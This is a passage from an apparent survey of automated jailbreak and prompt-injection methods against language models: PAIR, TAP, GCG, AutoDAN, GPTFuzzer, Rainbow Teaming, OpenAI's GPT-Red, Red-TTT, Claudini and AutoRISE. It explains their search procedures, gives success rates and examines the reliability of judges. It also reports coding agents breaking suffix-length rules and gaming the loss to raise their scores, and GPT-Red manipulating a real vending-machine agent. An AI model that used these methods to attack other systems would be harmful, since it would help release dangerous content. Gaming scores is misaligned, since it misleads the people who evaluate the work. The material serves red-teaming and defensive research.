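| Vicuna | 88% | 10 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 | 121 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 14 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | none |

The "twenty queries" of the title therefore refer to successful searches. Even with the failures included, PAIR needed far fewer queries than GCG, which used about 256,000 per request and succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% of those to Llama 2. Zou and colleagues had reported much higher rates for GCG, but with different requests and a different judge. Chao and colleagues chose a cautious judge, which missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in an expert-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless replies, so the true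 success rates could well be higher. A perplexity filter nearly eliminated GCG's successes on Vicuna but reduced PAIR's success rate only from 88% to 81%.

It is less clear that the feedback helped much. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, so the thirty fresh starts may have mattered more than the three rounds of revision. Very long conversations did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

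Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) in December 2023. Its attacker writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one, so the search branches like a tree. An evaluator discards revisions that have drifted off the subject before they use any queries. The program sends the rest and continues only from those with the best scores. In the word game, TAP might turn the question about old lights into four new ones, drop one about the price of candles, send the other three, and continue from the two that score best.

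In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with the simplest alternative, having the attacker write 120 prompts independently. Every method used the same budget and the same attacker, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of 200 harmful requests on which each method succeeded.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
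| Llama-3-8B | 15.0 | 7.0 | 49.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.0 | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0 | 14.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 |

Independent attempts did better in every comparison. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found the opposite when they let an attacker see its earlier results. The difference most likely comes from the attacker models. A small model may gain little from a long record of failures, while a frontier lab's internal model can diagnose them, and OpenAI's attacker also received richer feedback. The PAIR and TAP figures come from a re-run by researchers with a competing method, so they don't fairly represent what either method achieved when it was introduced.

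### Training a model to attack

Removing a model's refusals lets it write attacks on other models, but doesn't make it good at choosing ones that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several "uncensored" models as attackers against GPT-4.1. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on about 14% of requests with a single message, and did no better with up to five. An uncensored GPT-4o did about as badly in conversation, though it reached 46% on one set of requests when it followed Crescendo, an existing strategy for multi-turn attacks.

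Training supplies that knowledge. In GRPO, a method that several recent projects use, the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The training signal is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them. This happens often when the target is strong and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

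One remedy is a dense reward, which gives partial marks for attempts that don't fully succeed. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, using a small network that learned which kind of edit to make to a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it. The paper lists dense rewards and longer attacks as the two main drivers of success, but its results for dense rewards are more mixed. On two small Llama models, they raised success by about four percentage points, with overlapping confidence intervals. They lowered it from 63% to 46% on Qwen3-4B, and from 59% to 49% on a fourth model. When safeguard classifiers protected the targets, dense rewards did better in every combination, which fits the idea that partial marks help mainly when full success is rare. The attacker did worse with ten kinds of edit to choose from than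 with five, probably because it had more to learn from the same number of attempts.

A trained attacker is more useful if it can pursue goals it never saw in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker on one list of goals and tested it on another. A larger model wrote the scoring criteria for each training goal, but separate automatic detectors measured success on the new goals. Using separate detectors matters because an attacker can learn to score well on its training criteria without breaking the target. The trained model still beat the untrained one on the new goals. It started as an ordinary safety-trained model, so refusal training did not prevent it from becoming an attacker.

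### GPT-Red's self-play

OpenAI described its own trained attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production GPT-5 model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. They trained the attacker mostly on prompt injection and partly on jailbreaks.

In self-play, the attacker and the models it attacks, which the paper calls defenders, train at the same time. A round goes as follows.

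1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from search results, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender reveal (simulated) private data.
3. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, sees what happens, and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final version.
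4. Automatic checks reject a submission that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns 0.
5. The defender carries out its task with the planted text in place.
6. The program scores both sides and updates their weights.

The attacker earns its reward if the final version is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If it ignores the planted text but abandons the task, neither side earns anything. Without the task requirement, a defender could resist every attack by refusing to do any work.

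Jailbreak training uses a different score that measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and call only for a translation or similar change, because the reply would give the user no new information.

Some of the training tasks use harmless rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. In one task, GPT-Red found a four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Fourteen questions are enough to find any of the 10,000 possible PINs if each answer halves the range. In another task, the rules banned Unicode symbols, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese. Chinese characters are Unicode, so the check recorded a violation, though few people would consider it one. Wallace and colleagues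 say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

OpenAI used a population of defenders to address the "invisible" problem. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it had to find out what worked on the one it faced. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that broke one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. Training the defenders also mattered, because an attacker trained against defenders that did not improve became good at breaking them but was worse against new ones.

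### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.5

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the text that the human contestants had planted with text written by a model, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no chance to test its attack, did about as well as the humans on average. It did considerably better when it had access to the target, and GPT-Red did best.

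The comparison measured only how well the models could fill in text for scenarios and goals that the competition's organisers had already set. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people overall, since people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that it never produces.

Another test shows more clearly what training added. GPT-Red and untrained GPT-5.5 each made three runs attacking a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

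GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

### Hardening GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. It had trained models on attacks from weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues kept the stronger half of one set of attacks, several whole datasets and everything to do with coding agents out of its training. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the best held-out group and more than half in every other group, so close to half may still have worked in the worst one.

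GPT-Red attacked each recent model in a copy of the competition scenarios, and its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. This is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. But the test left out the product's filters and other protections, which would have lowered the rate.

A bigger problem is that GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6, the model it was testing, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks in particular. The attacks people wrote for the competition offer a partial check. After a person corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. But those people wrote their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Neither test shows how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker trained from scratch against it, or people who attacked it directly. OpenAI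 also built GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 and graded the results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, alongside their own attacker model. The success rate of one standard set of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The rate for a collection of well-known handwritten jailbreaks fell less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. These jailbreaks looked different from anything the attacker produced, and the researchers suspect that the attacker's lack of variety limited the improvement. The attacker also had to be capable from the start. When both models began untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

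### Learning during the attack

GPT-Red's weights stay fixed after training. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published Red-TTT, which keeps updating the attacker while it works on a single request. The attacker writes a small group of prompts, a judge scores the replies, and the program adjusts a small set of extra weights before the next group. The extra weights reset to zero for each new request.

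A search succeeds if any one prompt works, so the average quality of the prompts doesn't matter. Red-TTT therefore changes the training signal. For a group of n prompts it is

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n

where a larger β concentrates the signal on the best prompts. Suppose four prompts earn 0, 0, 1 and 2. The average is 0.75, so GRPO would encourage both the third prompt and the fourth. With β = 2, the signals are −0.23, −0.23, −0.13 and +0.60. Red-TTT discourages the third prompt even though it is better than average, and puts everything behind the fourth. The program also keeps the best prompts from earlier rounds and trains on them again, because the changed attacker might never write them a second time.

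Hu and colleagues tested Red-TTT on four targets with three kinds of attacker and 120 attempts per request. On average, Red-TTT succeeded on 72.4% of requests, compared with 55.9% for independent attempts. It did better in all twelve combinations of target and attacker, by 9 to 23 percentage points. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests on which independent attempts had failed. On Llama-3-8B, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT, though they don't claim that this ratio holds for other models.

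Red-TTT seems sensitive to changes in its design. Its success rate on Llama-3-8B was 66%, compared with 49% for independent attempts, but most changes to a single component lowered it to 46–50%. One classifier both supplied part of the reward and decided which attacks had succeeded, though Red-TTT kept its lead when Hu and colleagues had a different model judge some of the replies again. The budget counts prompts but not the extra computation for training. The attacker must also be an open model, because outsiders cannot update the weights of a closed one.

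### Does the attacker have to be as capable as the target?

Experiments so far suggest that training an attacker model can make up for a large difference in size. This matters for outside testers with small models, who would fall further behind with each new release if only an equally strong attacker could break a strong target. Bullwinkel and colleagues report success rates against GPT-4.1 for attackers of several sizes. The table gives the percentages for requests from AdvBench, with the figures before training calculated by subtracting the reported gains from the figures after training.

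| Attacker | Messages per attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 23.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 27.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 59.1 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model | 1 | 0.0 | 79.1 |

In conversations of up to five messages, the larger attacker model succeeded twice as often as the smaller one before training. After training, they succeeded equally often, though the larger one still led by 6.5 points on a second set of requests. An attacker with only three billion parameters, trained with a different method called SEMA, had a 92.3% success rate.

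Reasoning ability evidently helps only if the model is willing to use it for an attack. The reasoning model that scored zero before training was capable of attacking, but Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that such models often recognise that they are being asked to attack and censor themselves, or think for so long that the prompt loses focus. The researchers added a reward for short, committed reasoning, and the problem disappeared after about ten training steps. GPT-5.5, also a reasoning model, matched human contestants without any attack training. It was far more capable than the first model, and it may have had less reason to refuse because its task was to plant instructions in a document rather than to seek harmful advice.

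Chao and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2023. When attacking Vicuna, GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 69%, lower than Mixtral's 88% and even Vicuna's own 78%. They attributed this partly to GPT-3.5's safety training and partly to trouble with the format of its answers.

The target's capability doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds either. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack Anthropic models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were harder to break if they had been trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but not if they were plain language models or had only been instructed to behave well. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 120 independent attempts by the same small attacker broke both GPT-4.1 mini and the older Llama-3-8B on 49% of requests.

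None of these experiments varied the attacker's and the target's capability separately over a wide range while holding safety training constant. So they can't show how fast the attacker's success rate falls as the capability gap widens, or whether a small trained attacker that beats GPT-4.1 would have any success against a model hardened the way GPT-5.6 was.

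## How does evolutionary search improve prompts and attack programs?

Evolutionary search takes its terms from biology. The population is the set of prompts the program keeps, and each round is a generation. Fitness is a prompt's score, such as a judge's mark for the reply. Selection picks the parents of the next generation, and fitter prompts are more likely to be chosen. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a new prompt, for example the first sentence of one and the second sentence of the other. Mutation changes a single prompt by swapping a word or having an attacker model rephrase a sentence. Most programs also copy their best prompts unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

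None of these steps needs a gradient. GCG uses gradients to decide which tokens to try, whereas an evolutionary program needs only a score for each finished prompt. That score can come from a text check or a person, neither of which provides a gradient. The program can also replace whole sentences, a change far too large for a gradient to predict its effect. But a failed prompt doesn't show which of thousands of similar prompts might have worked.

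### Two generations by hand

Suppose a quiz assistant must never say "banana". A search program has a population of four prompts, each two sentences long. A prompt's fitness is the probability, in per cent, that the assistant's reply contains "banana", and the scores in this example are invented. The program selects parents with a probability proportional to their fitness.

| Generation | No. | Prompt | Origin | Fitness |
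|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | I'm visiting a zoo. What's the weather like? | Seed | 1 |
| | 2 | I'm feeding a monkey. How tall is it? | Seed | 4 |
| | 3 | I'm setting a table. Which fruit should I buy? | Seed | 12 |
| | 4 | I'm painting a wall. Which colour is cheerful? | Seed | 3 |
| First | 3 | I'm setting a table. Which fruit should I buy? | Elite | 12 |
| | 5 | I'm feeding a monkey. Which fruit should I buy? | Crossover of 2 and 3 | 35 |
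| | 6 | I'm setting a table. How tall is it? | Crossover of 2 and 3 | 0 |
| | 7 | I'm painting a wall. Which colour is sunny? | Mutation of 4 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | I'm feeding a monkey. Which fruit should I buy? | Elite | 35 |
| | 8 | I'm feeding a monkey. Which colour is sunny? | Crossover of 5 and 7 | 6 |
| | 9 | I'm painting a wall. Which fruit should I buy? | Crossover of 5 and 7 | 10 |
| | 10 | I'm feeding a monkey. Which yellow fruit should I buy? | Mutation of 5 | 80 |

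The starting scores add up to 20, so prompt 3 has a 60% chance in each draw and prompt 2 has 20%. Here the program draws both, and crossover combines the monkey and the fruit in one prompt. A program that kept only its best prompt would have dropped the monkey after the first round, because prompt 2 scored only 4. Crossover can only rearrange what the population already contains, so it took a mutation to add the word "yellow", which appeared in none of the seeds.

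### AutoDAN's readable prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, applied this kind of search to jailbreaks. They started from a jailbreak that users had written by hand and had a language model rephrase it many times to create the population. The fitness of a prompt is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, S = log p, where p is the probability that the target opens with the affirmative phrase. The program copies the best prompts and draws the other parents with probability

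Pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

A prompt that makes the opening twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent, because exp(log p) equals p. Parents exchange sentences, and a language model mutates some of their offspring by rephrasing them.

A second layer of the search works on single words. Each word gets the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and high-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. Without this layer, the loss stopped falling early in the run that Liu and colleagues plotted.

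AutoDAN computes no gradients, but its fitness score depends on the target model's token probabilities, so the attacker needs the model's weights or a service that returns those probabilities.

Liu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured each version's success rate on Llama 2. This rate is the share of AdvBench requests that Llama 2 actually answered, as judged by a language model.

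| Version | Success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak, no search | 3.5% | – |
| Basic genetic search from a plain prompt | 28.1% | 838 |
| Starting from the handwritten jailbreak | 42.1% | 767 |
| With a language model as mutator | 58.5% | 723 |
| With the search over words | 65.6% | 715 |
| GCG, for comparison | 43.1% | 922 |

The handwritten jailbreak almost never worked on Llama 2 by itself, but starting the search from it raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. The search over words added the least, and it slightly lowered the success rate on the weaker model, Vicuna, from 95.0% to 91.7%.

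These results come from Llama 2 without a system prompt. Liu and colleagues report that the search did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust one. This may partly explain why Jia and colleagues list AutoDAN at only 26% on the same model, though the judges may also have differed.

### GPTFuzzer's family tree

Software testers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program altered inputs until one makes it crash. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to chat models. It starts with a pool of jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a gap for a question. In every round, it picks a template, has a language model alter it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target. If a judge model classifies the reply as a successful attack, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise, GPTFUZZER discards it. The method needs only the target's text replies.

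Part of the motivation for using a fuzzer was a template that worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 but failed on a newer one. Adding some text at the beginning made it work on both versions. The developer's fix had blocked one prompt but not similar ones, which a fuzzer is well suited to finding.

The program has to decide which template to alter next. One standard rule gives each template the score

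r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is its average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. The second term favours templates with few trials. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A template with an average reward of 0.5 over 49 trials scores 0.71, and one that has failed in its only trial scores 1.07, so the failure gets another chance. After three more failures its score is about 0.68, and the program goes back to the first template.

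Yu and colleagues found this rule efficient but warn that, after an early success, the program can keep returning to one template and its descendants and miss better seeds elsewhere in the pool. To avoid this, they used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose which moves to explore. It arranges the pool as a tree, with each new template below the one it came from, and divides its attempts between promising branches and those it has rarely tried.

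GPTFuzzer reports success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when every human-written seed had failed. A template is also more practical than a prompt for one request, because the attacker can insert a new question into it without searching again.

### Rainbow Teaming's grid

AutoDAN stops when it has a prompt that works. GPTFuzzer collects many, but nothing prevents them from being versions of the same trick. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, wanted a collection that was varied by construction. They adapted MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, which sorts candidates into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. If d(x) is the cell a prompt x belongs to and f(x) is its fitness, the program looks for a separate winner in every cell z:

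x*(z) = the x with the highest f(x) among all x for which d(x) = z

An ordinary genetic search looks for the highest f(x) overall, so a second-best prompt has no lasting value. The grid keeps such a prompt for as long as it has the highest f(x) in its cell.

*Rainbow Teaming* uses a grid of 100 cells, with ten types of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other.

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, and a different cell to aim for. It favours cells whose current prompts are weak.
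2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the type of risk and then for the style.
3. The program discards the result if it is too similar to its parent.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the less safe answer keeps the place.

For the banana assistant, the rows might be cooking, animals and painting, and the columns riddles, rhymes and translations. A riddle that works for cooking may need only small changes to work for animals. Samvelyan and colleagues call such prompts stepping stones and tested their value by running two versions of the method without them. One wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other altered prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method.

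After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna. These percentages cover only the prompts the search kept, so they don't measure how often an attempt succeeded during the search. Success stayed at 90% or higher on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model on the collected prompts made it more resistant, including to a second round of the same search.

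The finished grid helps a developer find patterns in the failures. If riddles make the assistant say "banana" in every row but translations do so only in the cooking row, the developer should fix the weakness to riddles first. A list of 100 successes from one trick could not show this pattern. But the grid covers only the risks and styles that its designers thought of, and each cell holds one example, which shows little about how many other prompts would cause the same failure. If a cell has no successful prompt, the model may be safe there or the search may have been too weak.

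### When every prompt scores the same

Selection works only if prompts have different scores. If all N prompts in a population have equal fitness, AutoDAN's formula gives each a 1/N probability of being selected, and the search becomes random. Suppose the quiz company adds a filter that answers every prompt in the table with the same refusal. The monkey prompt and the weather prompt then both score 0, so the program is equally likely to select either. If one new prompt in a thousand would get through, the program needs about a thousand attempts on average, as many as random guessing would.

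GPTFuzzer has a simple form of this problem because it adds prompts to its pool only after they succeed. Token probabilities or partial marks from the judge can reveal some differences between prompts that all fail. Starting from seeds that nearly work also helps. Boundary point jailbreaking (Davies et al.) needs only one bit of feedback per query, which indicates whether the query was flagged.

Scores can also tie at the top of the scale. If a judge scores replies from 1 to 10, even a better prompt can't displace one that has a 10. Samvelyan and colleagues avoided this by having the judge compare two replies directly, taking a majority vote over several comparisons and swapping the order of the replies. They add that language models agree with people more often when comparing replies than when grading them one at a time. Comparison doesn't help at the bottom of the scale, where the two replies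 are nearly identical refusals.

These searches are much less effective against newer models. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-ran the older methods on models from 2024 and 2025 and measured the share of requests with which the target fully complied. The last column is the average over all seven targets.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 Chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
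|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 33.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 79.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 35.4% |

Nearly uniform refusals could explain the low figures for Claude, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers were also promoting their own method, EvoSynth, which evolves the program that writes the prompts and succeeded on 85.5% of requests to the same Claude model.

### From evolving prompts to evolving programs

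AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming search within a procedure that people designed. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents, which are language models that can write and run software, improved the procedure itself. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, had a library of more than 30 published attacks and their results. These attacks included GCG, many of its descendants and some methods that use no gradients. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new attack algorithm, ran it and examined the score, without writing any suffixes by hand.

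Every algorithm got the same budget, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Without that limit, the agent could have lowered the loss just by running an old method for longer. The final comparisons used targets that the agent had not seen during development.

The target in the first experiment was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 19 of the 40 (47.5%) past the classifier. Algorithms from two independent runs of the agent got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) past it. Each run produced 100 versions, and the paper reports the one that did best on the test requests. This probably inflates the agent's results a little, though the earlier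 method was also the best of 33.

In the second experiment, the agent designed algorithms to make small open models print ten random tokens, a task with no harmful content. The researchers then used the best algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist such attacks. The injected text had to make the model print the single word "Hacked" instead of answering a harmless instruction. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings. The figures in the abstract of *Claudini* changed between versions of the paper, and the ones here are the latest.

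The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but it still had to compute a new suffix using that model's gradients. The result therefore doesn't show that the suffixes themselves work on models whose weights are secret.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, took a similar approach at Microsoft without using gradients. Their coding agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts in ordinary language. After each edit, the program attacks a set of models for five minutes and gets the score

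0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets)

The success term in the score is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models classify as harmful. The other terms reward prompts that differ from one another and from recent ones, and successes that cover more types of harm and more target models. The agent keeps an edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the previous version. AutoRISE therefore has a population of one, but the agent also has information about which techniques failed on which models and can use it to change the program.

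Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite the program mattered by running three versions of an agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The version that could change only numerical settings averaged 46% success in the last cycles. The version that could also add new techniques averaged 64%, and the one that could rewrite everything averaged 79%. The best single cycles of the last two versions were much closer, at 83% and 85%. The unrestricted agent seems to have done better mainly because it kept finding new prompts after the agent that could only add techniques and change settings had begun to repeat itself. Each version was run only once, on one target, so chance may account for some of the gap.

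The prompts from a full run on four mid-level models worked on 40.0% of attempts against five models that the agent had not used for development. The best existing collection of jailbreak prompts worked on 23.0%, but it and the other comparison collections were fixed lists that nobody had adapted to the targets. The success rate of the agent's prompts ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1 mini, a close relative of one of the development models, to 3% on GPT-5.2. A second run developed prompts on two better-defended models and raised success on o4-mini from about 11% to 27%, but o4-mini was one of those two models.

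### New methods or new combinations?

In *Claudini*, most of the progress came from merging two or more published attacks and then adjusting their settings. The best algorithm from the random-token experiment descended from one such merger, which the agent followed with 46 variants that differed only in their numerical settings. This record supports the paper's discussion section, which reports no fundamental algorithmic novelty, although the abstract claims that agents can discover "novel algorithms".

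Tuning alone doesn't explain the results, however, and choosing which methods to merge evidently helped too. The researchers also gave 25 of the published attacks to Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, with 100 trials each. Optuna's best loss was 1.41. The agent beat that with its sixth algorithm and eventually reached 0.12.

The few ideas that *Claudini* counts as new are ways to restart a search that has stopped improving. Even these have precedents. One of the ideas, iterated local search, is a general optimisation technique that was in a handbook by 2003. The paper suggests that its set-up may have limited the agents, because they could test only complete attacks and had little chance to investigate why a half-formed idea failed.

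Agents also raise their scores without discovering better attacks. Late in one run, the Claude agent began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points, which lowered the loss in development but didn't improve results on the held-out requests. An agent based on GPT-5.5 copied the random target tokens into the starting suffix, which produced a very low loss but a weaker attack on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods.

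AutoRISE's results were similar. In the run on mid-level models, 90% of the successful prompts used three of the nine techniques that the researchers had supplied. In the run on better-defended models, those techniques stalled at 1–2% success, and two additions by the agent eventually produced 97% of the successes. One addition was a form of encoding, a family already among the nine, and the other was a variant of many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues had published in 2024, though Gautam and colleagues call both inventions. The agent's instructions also contained a list of techniques and hints for frontier models.

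Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that EvoSynth invents new attack mechanisms. Their main evidence is that its prompts differ more from one another than those of X-Teaming, an earlier system, with a median distance of 0.82 compared with 0.63. This is weak evidence, because the same trick can be worded in many ways. The attack programs EvoSynth writes clearly help, whether or not the ideas in them are new. When the researchers replaced the part that writes them with something simpler, average success fell from 95.9% to 68.1%.

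The agent in *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16 known techniques and can refine one, combine several or write a new one for failures that the others don't cover. Average success on AdvBench requests to five recent models rose from 56.7% before this evolution, with 10 queries per request, to 74.2% after it, with 30. TAP, a tree search from 2023 that evolves no techniques, went from 62.8% to 75.1% with the same increase in queries, so much of the apparent gain from evolution may come from the extra queries. GPT-5.4 is an exception, where success rose by 49 points for *JailbreakSkill* and by 9 for TAP.

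The most direct evidence on whether the agents can invent attacks comes from a *Claudini* run in which they started with GCG alone. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12 without it, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude also used its internet access to find another published attack. Removing that access would make the test stricter, but the agents could still remember published attacks from their training data.

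## How far can reported success rates be trusted?

Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 range from 2% (Chao and colleagues) to 56% (Zou and colleagues) when the algorithm searches for a separate suffix for each request. The tests used the same algorithm and model, but different requests, search settings, numbers of tries and judges. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell how much those choices affected it.

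### Counting missing refusals

The simplest way to score an attack is to search the model's reply for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count the attack as a success if none appears. Zou and colleagues used this check, and many others copied it. If a model asked for a poem about the sea replies "Sure, here is a poem about the sea" and stops without writing one, the check still records a success. It also records a success if the reply is a string of random symbols. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false, and this also counted as a successful attack.

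GCG is especially likely to produce such false successes because its loss rewards an affirmative opening, and a reply that opens that way seldom contains a refusal phrase. The search and the judge therefore test for nearly the same thing, and neither checks the rest of the reply.

Two tools from 2024 were designed to fix this. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, combines a shared list of harmful requests with a classifier trained to judge the replies. Wan and colleagues describe the classifier as testing whether a reply is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, so an empty "Sure" should fail. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to detect "empty jailbreaks", replies that don't refuse but are of no use to the attacker. It scores replies from 0 to 1. Papers that use the same tool at least share a definition of success. But of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues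 reviewed, 14 still checked for refusal phrases and 23 gave no definition of harm.

Wan and colleagues also ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies, which Llama 2 and Llama 3 had given to GCG attacks. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and found 48 real successes. The table shows four of the judges, and its last column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Real successes found, out of 48 | False successes | Success rate |
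|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Human label | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |

Only 13 of the 58 replies that OpenAI Moderation counted as successful attacks were real successes, even though its overall rate looks reasonable. It scores the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed many successful attacks that asked for misinformation. As a result, the two tools ranked the models' safety in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed almost no difference between the two models.

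Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on what counts as a success. When a model scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The human labels also depended on how success was defined. Instructions for weapons or hacking counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

### Model judges on the output of attacks

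All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 real successes, so a judge can be right about most replies and still be unreliable on the few that determine the success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrates on such hard cases. Its researchers ran five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. Human labellers judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages). They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Three of the judges were right between 51% and 59% of the time. Changing the score threshold didn't help much, because harmful replies hardly scored higher than harmless ones.

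Error rates depend heavily on the kind of reply, and StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, so the result doesn't mean that these judges are no better than a coin flip on every reply. PAIR's judge, for example, had a 7% false-alarm rate on a labelled sample. At that rate, it would have flagged hundreds of replies in up to 9,000 queries to Claude 2.1, but it flagged none.

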